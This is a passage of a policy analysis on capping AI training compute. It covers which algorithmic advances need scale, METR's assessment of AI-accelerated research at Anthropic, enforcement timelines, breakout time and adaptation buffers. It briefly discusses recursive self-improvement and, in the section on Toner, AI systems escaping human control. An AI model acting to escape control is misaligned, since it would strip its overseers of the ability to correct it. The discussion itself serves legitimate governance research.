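A cap might still keep researchers from finding the best methods if those methods help only in large runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025), a study from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, sorted seven advances in language models into two groups. Compute-independent advances helped about equally at small and large scale, while compute-dependent advances helped little, or did harm, until the compute increased. The study measured each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute an older method needs to reach a given performance divided by the compute the new method needs.

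The classification rests mostly on published results. Sanderson and colleagues also experimented on small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They trained each on public web text for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full training run, and recorded how soon a modified model reached the unmodified model's final error. They did not compare the transformer with older designs or test mixture of experts, which activates only a few parts of a large model for each token.

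| Advance | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | – | – |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | – | – |
| Sparse attention (compares each token with only some earlier ones) | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
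| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation (keeps training stable) | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| FlashAttention (cuts memory traffic on the chip) | Independent | 1×, but 2–4× faster | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| The three independent advances together | Independent | – | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The published gains of the four compute-dependent advances multiply to between about 670× and 3,850×, while those of the three compute-independent ones multiply to 2.8×. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025), a member of the team, estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of all past gains. He concludes that hardware controls would slow progress but not halt it.

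The experiments add less support than the table suggests. The two model sizes differ only about twofold. The combined gain from the "independent" advances halved from one size to the other, although such gains are supposed to hold at every scale. At the larger size, both attention methods finished with a lower error than the unmodified model. By the study's definition, that should give a gain of at least 1×, so the values below 1× look like a mistake. The study also leaves out better data and post-training.

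A bigger problem with applying the result to a cap is that the amount of compute counted as "large" can be far below the cap. The transformer's gain comes from a 2017 translation experiment whose base model took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, which one H100 at 40% of peak speed could do in a little over two hours. Sanderson and colleagues place the main benefits of mixture of experts above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the MIRI cap. Researchers could probably have discovered every advance in the sample even under a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

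Josephson discusses a related objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that laboratories can extrapolate from small experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs are at frontier scale. Josephson replies that "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to spot compute-dependent methods. A hundred H100s running at 40% of peak speed for a week perform about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which is far below any cap discussed here but above the level at which MIRI would require approval.

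Some methods do need large training runs to show their value. The Epoch AI essay on software progress cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. It adds that training on human feedback and training models to reason would plausibly have been wasted on a model like GPT-2, but became very important at the scale of GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A cap of 10^24 FLOP might have kept researchers from discovering that those two methods were useful, and a cap of 10^26 could do the same for the next such method. This argument that a cap would slow the fall in costs is stronger for lower caps.

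### More effort below the cap

Progress at a fixed scale has been fast even without a cap to encourage it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's error level 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year. The Epoch AI essay compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's much later gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training compute and scored substantially higher on a broad test of knowledge. The essay estimates a rate of 2× to 5× a year from such comparisons.

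A cap would direct more effort to this work. A company with 100,000 H100s could carry out more than 1,200 runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% of peak speed. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, each run would be a full-scale test, so researchers would not have to guess whether a method that works in a small run will work in the final one. Sanderson and colleagues point out that rich organisations may be best placed to find compute-independent methods too, because they can try more of them. They quote Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, who hopes that automated search will let researchers sift through ideas 100 times faster.

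Followers would also keep the strong models that existed before the cap as teachers for distillation, and as assistants in their own research.

### AI systems as research staff

The best evidence on AI assistance comes from one company, Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, studied the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks between August and October 2026. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

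Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and drops to 1.4× when METR includes other companies' models. Most of the tests have clear right answers, unlike much real work. Employees using the best internal model estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. If they are even roughly right, most of that gain is not reaching the final model, perhaps because experiments or decisions slow the work.

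These figures could matter a great deal for a capability ceiling. Earlier estimates put growth in training compute at 4× a year and software progress at 3×, for a combined 12×. If overall progress ran 1.9 times as fast and compute growth stayed the same, software would have to improve about 28× a year. At 1.4 times as fast, it would have to improve about 8× a year. Anthropic's actual starting rates are not public and may be quite different, but even 8× is above the 3× to 6× that seemed reasonable for a leader.

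Outsiders cannot check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Under a cap, companies would have a stronger reason for secrecy, because better methods would be one of the few advantages left to them.

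Faster progress is also different from progress that sustains itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without any growth in staff, compute or other outside inputs. The condition is

s + c × m > 1

Here s is the percentage change in the pace of software improvement when existing software efficiency rises by 1%. It is usually below 1 because ideas get harder to find. The percentage gain in AI capability from the same rise in efficiency is m, and c is the percentage gain in research pace when capability rises by 1%. The product c × m is the feedback from better AI to better research.

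The paper estimates that, to meet the condition, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers suggest about 9% since coding agents appeared. The gap has been narrowing, and both numbers are very uncertain. The paper came out seven weeks before METR's assessment, which found no significant bottleneck to further acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that simple extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's figures show a speed-up while compute was still growing, so they don't establish that the condition holds. McCandlish also reports METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

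A cap would test the condition, because it would fix training compute while software kept improving. If the condition held, a fixed cap would limit capability less and less, at an increasing rate. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this plausible once AI can do all of the research. They estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and a cap would free many such chips. Their main evidence is that in image recognition, each doubling of total research effort has doubled training efficiency about 1.4 times, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Any value above 1 would let fully automated research accelerate on fixed hardware.

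The Epoch AI essay is more sceptical, arguing that such estimates credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. Under a cap, the runs would stop growing and those gains would end. Better data might get around the problem, since developers can improve it without a larger run. On balance, a cap well above the scale of ordinary experiments looks unlikely to slow software progress much, and heavy use of AI researchers could speed it up.

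### A narrower gap and weaker defenders

A cap would narrow the gap between leaders and followers. As a rough example, suppose a leader can afford a $150 million run of 10^26 FLOP and a follower can spend $10 million, a fifteenth as much. If the leader's compute grew 4× a year and the follower's grew 1.49× a year through cheaper chips alone, the leader would have about 290 times as much after three years. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the leader would have only 4.5 times as much after three years, and the two would be equal after about seven. The uncapped gap may be growing more slowly than in this example, since the largest known run hardly changed in size in the year to mid-2026.

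Under a cap, followers would close the software gap more slowly than usual, because they would have fewer models stronger than their own to copy. The leaders would also keep their unpublished methods to themselves.

A narrower gap would weaken the protection that Pilz and colleagues expect from the leaders' stronger models. They think that near a limit on performance, leaders could still use their larger stock of chips for defence by running more copies of their models or running them faster. Whether that is enough would depend on whether the field favours attack or defence. In biology, for example, even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

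Defenders could keep using models trained before the cap, but the advantage of those models would fade. With software progress of 3× a year, lawful runs of 10^26 FLOP would match a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about as much as Grok 4 used, after about a year and a half. Anyone who secretly trained a model of that size with current methods would have the same year-and-a-half lead over every law-abiding defender.

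Supporters of a cap can answer that defenders need stronger models only if the models everyone can train are dangerous. If those models' capabilities stay low enough, equal access to them does little harm. But a fixed compute cap does not stop capabilities from rising, so followers would be catching up with models that improve every year.

### The jump when a cap ends

Another worry is that the progress a cap held back would come all at once when the cap ended. Suppose a cap of 10^26 FLOP lasts three years, while companies keep buying chips at a rate that would have let the largest run grow 4× a year. When the cap ends, they could train with 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP, 64 times the old limit. At the previous combined rate of 12× a year, that is about 20 months of progress in a single training run. A lower cap would make the jump larger. If governments lifted a cap of 10^24 FLOP, companies could return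 to runs the size of Grok 4, a 500-fold increase, without buying any new chips.

Even so, if software had improved at the same rate with or without the cap, the first large run after it would produce a model no better than the one companies would have had by then anyway. The cap would have delayed dangerous abilities for three years and made their arrival more sudden. The outcome would be worse than no cap only if the cap had sped up software progress. If freed chips and researchers had raised the rate of software improvement from 3× to 6× a year over those three years, the first run after the cap would be equivalent to one eight times as large without a cap.

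Several things would make the jump smaller or slower. Companies might not build very large clusters if they were forbidden to use them, and building them later would take time. Methods tuned for runs of 10^26 FLOP might fail at 64 times that size, so developers would need intermediate tests. On the other hand, methods whose advantage grows with scale would give a larger advantage in a large run than anyone had measured below the cap.

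Governments could also raise the cap in steps, and watch what each larger generation of models could do before allowing the next. Eth and Davidson suggest that policy might aim for a constant rate of progress. They also suspect that governments may swing between restriction and relaxation, as they did with COVID lockdowns, and a cap that went on and off would produce a jump each time it was lifted.

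Lifting the cap in stages works only if governments choose when it ends. If one actor breaks the cap, that actor alone makes the jump, using methods improved over three years that everyone else has tried only on small runs. A secret run of 10^27 FLOP would be ten times the cap, equivalent to about two years of software progress at 3× a year, and nobody else would have a comparable model.

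## How long a cap could be enforced

A secret training run becomes more likely as more actors become able to attempt one. We can roughly estimate how long a government could prevent one by assuming that enforcement fails once more actors are able to attempt a run than the government can watch.

Every able actor needs a cluster, so the number of sufficiently large clusters can stand in for the number of actors. On the earlier assumption about cluster sizes, a run that needs a tenth of the compute is within reach of ten times as many clusters. If N_0 clusters can exceed the cap when it takes effect, and the enforcer can watch W clusters, enforcement fails after T years:

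T = ln(W ÷ N_0) ÷ ln(q × a)

Here q is the factor by which the world's stock of AI computing power grows each year. It includes growth in spending as well as cheaper chips, so it is larger than the gain in price-performance. As before, a is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. For a fixed cap, a is set to 1. Under a capability ceiling, legislators lower the cap by a factor of a each year, so smaller clusters can exceed it.

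### Three scenarios

All three scenarios start with a cap of 10^26 FLOP, which about 180 clusters could exceed within nine and a half months. The enforcer can watch either 700 sites, about as many nuclear facilities as the IAEA monitors, or 7,000. The growth rates are:

- **Slow:** q = 1.27 and a = 1.9. These are the slow ends of the ranges that Scharre used in 2024, with price-performance doubling every 2.9 years and the compute needed halving every 13 months. Buyers would also have to stop increasing their spending.
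- **Today's rates:** q = 2, roughly the growth implied by chip shipments in late 2025, and a = 10, the best guess in Epoch AI's essay on software progress.
- **Fast:** q = 3, which assumes that shipments keep rising steeply, and a = 20, the rate Scher forecast for followers.

The table gives the number of years until enforcement fails.

| Scenario | Fixed cap, 700 sites | Fixed cap, 7,000 sites | Capability ceiling, 700 sites | Capability ceiling, 7,000 sites |
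|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5.7 | 15 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Today's rates | 2.0 | 5.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Fast | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

At today's rates, an agency ten times the size of the IAEA's network could enforce a fixed cap for about five years but a capability ceiling for little more than one year. By then, the cap needed to maintain the ceiling would have fallen to about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which a cluster of 600 H100s could exceed.

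These dates are less precise than they look in the table. The chance of an undetected breach rises steadily with the number of actors able to exceed the cap, so an enforcer would lose control gradually. The count of 180 clusters is also a rough estimate, but the dates depend on its logarithm. If the true number were 360, a ceiling would fail about three months sooner at today's rates and a fixed cap a year sooner.

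The next table changes one input at a time, starting from today's rates and 7,000 sites.

| Change | Fixed cap (years) | Capability ceiling (years) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| Stock of computing power grows 1.27× a year | 15 | 1.4 |
| Stock of computing power stops growing | no end | 1.6 |
| Compute needed falls 3× a year | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Compute needed stops falling | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Enforcer can watch 70,000 sites | 8.6 | 2.0 |
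| Cap starts at 10^27 FLOP | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Cap starts at 10^25 FLOP | 1.9 | 0.4 |

How long a fixed cap could be enforced depends mainly on growth in computing power. Software progress matters most for a capability ceiling, so even halting growth in the chip stock would extend a ceiling by only about four months. Growth in computing power could also slow without any policy. Scharre cites a physics-based estimate that GPU price-performance will stop improving between 2027 and 2035, as transistors approach the size of a silicon atom.

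Setting the initial cap ten times higher extends the time it can be enforced by about as much as monitoring ten times as many sites, but it permits more capable models. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP would fail on the first day by this definition, because about 19,000 clusters could already exceed it. The draft treaty would therefore move chips from small clusters into fewer, monitored buildings.

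### What researchers expect

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed their treaty was technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it then. They hoped to maintain the halt for decades if necessary, but they named several developments that could undermine it. AI systems able to do AI research could find more efficient algorithms by themselves, and governments would then have to control running models as well as training them. A different approach to building AI might need far less compute than current methods. Chips would spread further, and states might build secret facilities, which Scher and colleagues thought probably did not yet exist.

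They were much less hopeful about a halt that left countries out. They estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These estimates cover the time until somebody reaches the present frontier, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence.

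Scharre's work suggests how long governments could hold back an outsider by denying it new chips. In his projection, a frontier model that costs $1.5 billion to train in 2026 would cost over $10 billion for an actor limited to old chips. Better algorithms would reduce the cost of matching that model to around $50 million by 2030. He concluded that actors limited to old chips could match frontier models two to three years late.

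The $50 million doesn't follow from his main assumption that the compute needed halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, it falls about 52-fold in four years, and the $10 billion run would still cost about $190 million. A 200-fold fall requires halving about every 6.3 months, which is within his range of 5.3 to 13 months. His estimate of the delay holds up better. The outsider's cost is about 6.7 times as high, and at his central rate algorithmic progress would offset that disadvantage in just under two years. If algorithms improved 10× a year, they would offset it in ten months, which is closer to the short lags of Chinese open-weight models.

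The best-known plan for a longer delay is the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen describes the plan as spreading development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, cites a colleague's estimate of a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or degrade significantly within ten years. It puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement at about 20%. If the 50% came from a constant yearly risk, that risk would be about 6.7%, and the agreement would have a 71% chance of lasting five years and a 25% chance of lasting twenty. But the yearly risk would probably rise as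 training gets cheaper and more actors become able to exceed the cap.

The same team estimates that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of global compute. That is about 100,000 of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month at 40% of peak speed. The plan can tolerate this because lawful developers would keep training larger models under supervision and a project using smuggled chips could not keep pace, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, another co-author. A strict cap lacks this protection because lawful developers could not train larger models. The 0.5% estimate also shows that enforcement can fail even when very few actors are able to break the cap, if one of them is a large state.

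The plan's supporters think it is unlikely to happen. Rodriguez and Cox report odds of 5–20% that governments will adopt it or something like it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that verification does not settle the bargaining between the United States and China. The deal would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse to allow. If the deal instead preserved the American lead, Beijing would see it as containment.

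Other sceptics expect a shorter delay. One view in the forum discussion *Is pausing AI possible* is that the best policies could delay superhuman AI by no more than a couple of years. On this view, a strictly enforced compute threshold would slow progress by only a factor of two to four, because developers would spread training across sites and use their compute more efficiently. The low end is close to the factor of about 2.3 calculated earlier for a fixed cap.

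*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* uses a rule from decision theory called minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. A country that pauses may find that a rival has secretly overtaken it for good, while a country that cheats risks only a limited penalty if caught, so the paper concludes that each country cheats. This assumes that cheaters keep control of what they build. If superintelligence might destroy the country that built it, which is the main reason for a pause, the worst outcome of cheating has no obvious limit either. Minimax regret also ignores probabilities, so it doesn't account for good inspections making successful cheating unlikely.

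### How quickly a violator could reach danger

The scenarios above assume that an enforcer who is watching an actor can stop it in time. *AI breakout time*, an essay from September 2026, focuses on whether the enforcer would have enough time. It proposes setting a limit on AI capabilities low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted models to dangerous ones. The precedent is the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb.

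AI differs from uranium because each model helps researchers build the next one. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability may therefore take less time than the fifth before it, and a higher limit leaves the enforcer less time to react. The essay recommends a margin of two to three years because such forecasts are unreliable. Inspectors and governments can still act if an estimated three years turns out to be one, but they may not be able to if an estimated year turns out to be four months.

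The essay puts fully automated AI research only one to two years away at current rates, so by its own standard the limit would have to be below the best models of 2026. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* considers a later stage, when violators could use millions of expert-level AIs. It warns that if detecting a breach took several days, runaway AI improvement could be over before anyone responded. An enforcer with few actors to watch could therefore still fail because it had too little time to respond.

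### Ways to make a cap last longer

At today's rates, the formula has the number of clusters able to pass a given capability ceiling growing by a factor of 20 in a year, from 180 to 3,600. An agency that can oversee 7,000 sites loses control on the same date whenever the cap begins, so starting a year later leaves less than three months in which the cap can be enforced. Starting early therefore helps most if governments also use the time to slow growth in chips and progress in software.

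There are also political reasons to start early. *Mitigating pause failures*, by the campaign group PauseAI, points out that negotiating a treaty could take many years and that an early pause leaves a margin of safety in case of unexpected breakthroughs in algorithms. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues that developers close to human-level AI would find reasons to continue, because stopping would mean a certain loss of profit while the danger of continuing would be uncertain.

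A cap would forgo the benefits of models that would have been safe, and possibly some useful safety research. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, safety work done before the invention of the transformer would mostly have been wasted on designs that nobody uses now. A badly timed pause could also use up political support, and more computing power would be available when it ended than when it began.

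**Tracking chips** increases the number of clusters an enforcer can watch, and a freeze on chip production would stop the number of clusters from growing. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. They put the cost of the initial verification hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, with perhaps 0.1–1% added to the price of each new data centre. That is cheap compared with the industry's spending on chips. The remaining 1% of compute would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 20 clusters of 10,000.

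A register would also have to cover the chips already sold. Scher and colleagues think registration could not be voluntary, because China and the United States would each suspect the other of hiding chips.

Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would go further. Scher and colleagues think a violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they expect strong verification and enforcement to be enough, and because people would lose the safe uses of existing AI models.

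**Restricting research** would help a capability ceiling more than any other single measure. At today's rates, a complete halt to software progress would let an agency watching 7,000 sites enforce the ceiling for 5.3 years instead of 1.2. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could monitor the necessary people, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance frontier AI. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues compare the restrictions to those on nuclear and chemical weapons research.

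A research ban would restrict scientific freedom and put researchers under observation. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers but consider a race to superintelligence a greater threat to freedom. The ban would also have to work almost perfectly, because one published method can help everyone at once. *AI breakout time* predicts that some forbidden research would leak despite a ban, and proposes lowering the cap again and deleting the strongest models allowed under the old cap.

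In *AI 2040*, training methods are public while governments control the large clusters. Its planners expect companies to invest less in new algorithms if competitors can copy them immediately. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that a covert project could use about 38% of all progress under this openness, compared with 7% if governments kept algorithms secret. But the public would see about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions under openness, and none under strict secrecy. The trade-off between limiting covert projects and informing the public is real, but these figures are one co-author's rough guesses.

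**Protecting model weights.** A follower that can't copy or steal strong models has to rely on published methods and public data. If this slowed its software progress from 10× to 3–6× a year, the ceiling in the today's-rates scenario would last 1.5 to 2 years instead of 1.2. A follower can also distil a model through its public service, so companies would have to restrict customers' access as well as prevent theft, and would lose some revenue.

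Deleting the strongest models would protect them completely, but nobody could use them anymore. Actors trying to catch up could still start from the best open-weight models, so deletion becomes less useful each time a developer releases a strong open-weight model.

### How long a cap needs to last

Supporters of a cap can reply that it only has to last until it has served its purpose. If the purpose is to prepare for misuse, a short period may be enough. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its spread to bad actors an "adaptation buffer". Heim and Pilz's critical period is much the same idea.

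Toner thinks governments can track the largest training runs, but cannot indefinitely stop a given ability, such as attacking a power grid, from spreading as it gets cheaper. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. Controls would become both more intrusive and less effective.

She would therefore use the buffer to strengthen society. To prepare for cyberattacks, governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, support new defensive software and plan for recovery. For biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and fund vaccines that work against many pathogens. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also argues for measures that avoid, defend against or remedy harm, alongside limits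 on the technology.

According to Toner, governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, for instance by keeping the newest models private, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. A cap could delay the spread, but a cap that binds everyone might make forecasting harder. If no developer is allowed to train a model with a new capability, defenders have nothing to test and no strong model to help them prepare. A rule that let a few supervised developers exceed the limit would give defenders more warning than an equal limit for all.

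The buffer may already be too short for some defences. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek roughly matched the reasoning ability of OpenAI's o1 within months, and open-weight models trailed the frontier in cyber capabilities by six to seven months in 2026. Even one extra year of enforcement would more than double the time available. Software companies could fix many weaknesses in that time, but building new vaccine factories or replacing old control systems in power plants would probably take longer.

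Toner accepts that adaptation could fail if AI advances very fast or several threats arrive at once. She limits the argument to misuse and is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control. Scher and colleagues add that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may remain far cheaper than any defence. For those attacks, a longer buffer would only postpone the harm unless governments could also keep attackers from getting the materials they need.

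If the cap is meant to allow time to solve alignment, nobody knows how long the work would take. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough. They would lift the limits only after alignment researchers had solved problems for years and agreed that their methods worked, and after governments had controls against misuse. A capability ceiling would not last that long in any of the three scenarios. A fixed cap might last that long in the slow scenario, but the capability it allowed would keep rising.

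Extra time may also achieve little by itself. *AI pause will likely backfire* points out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no system resembling a general intelligence to study and worked mostly on theory. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that the necessary research might take hundreds or thousands of years at human speed, and that capable AI systems could complete it much sooner. It therefore favours raising capability slowly under supervision over a long halt at a low level. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones too dangerous to trust with it.

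Scher and colleagues expect that if alignment is still unsolved when enforcement begins to fail, government leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project building superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves.
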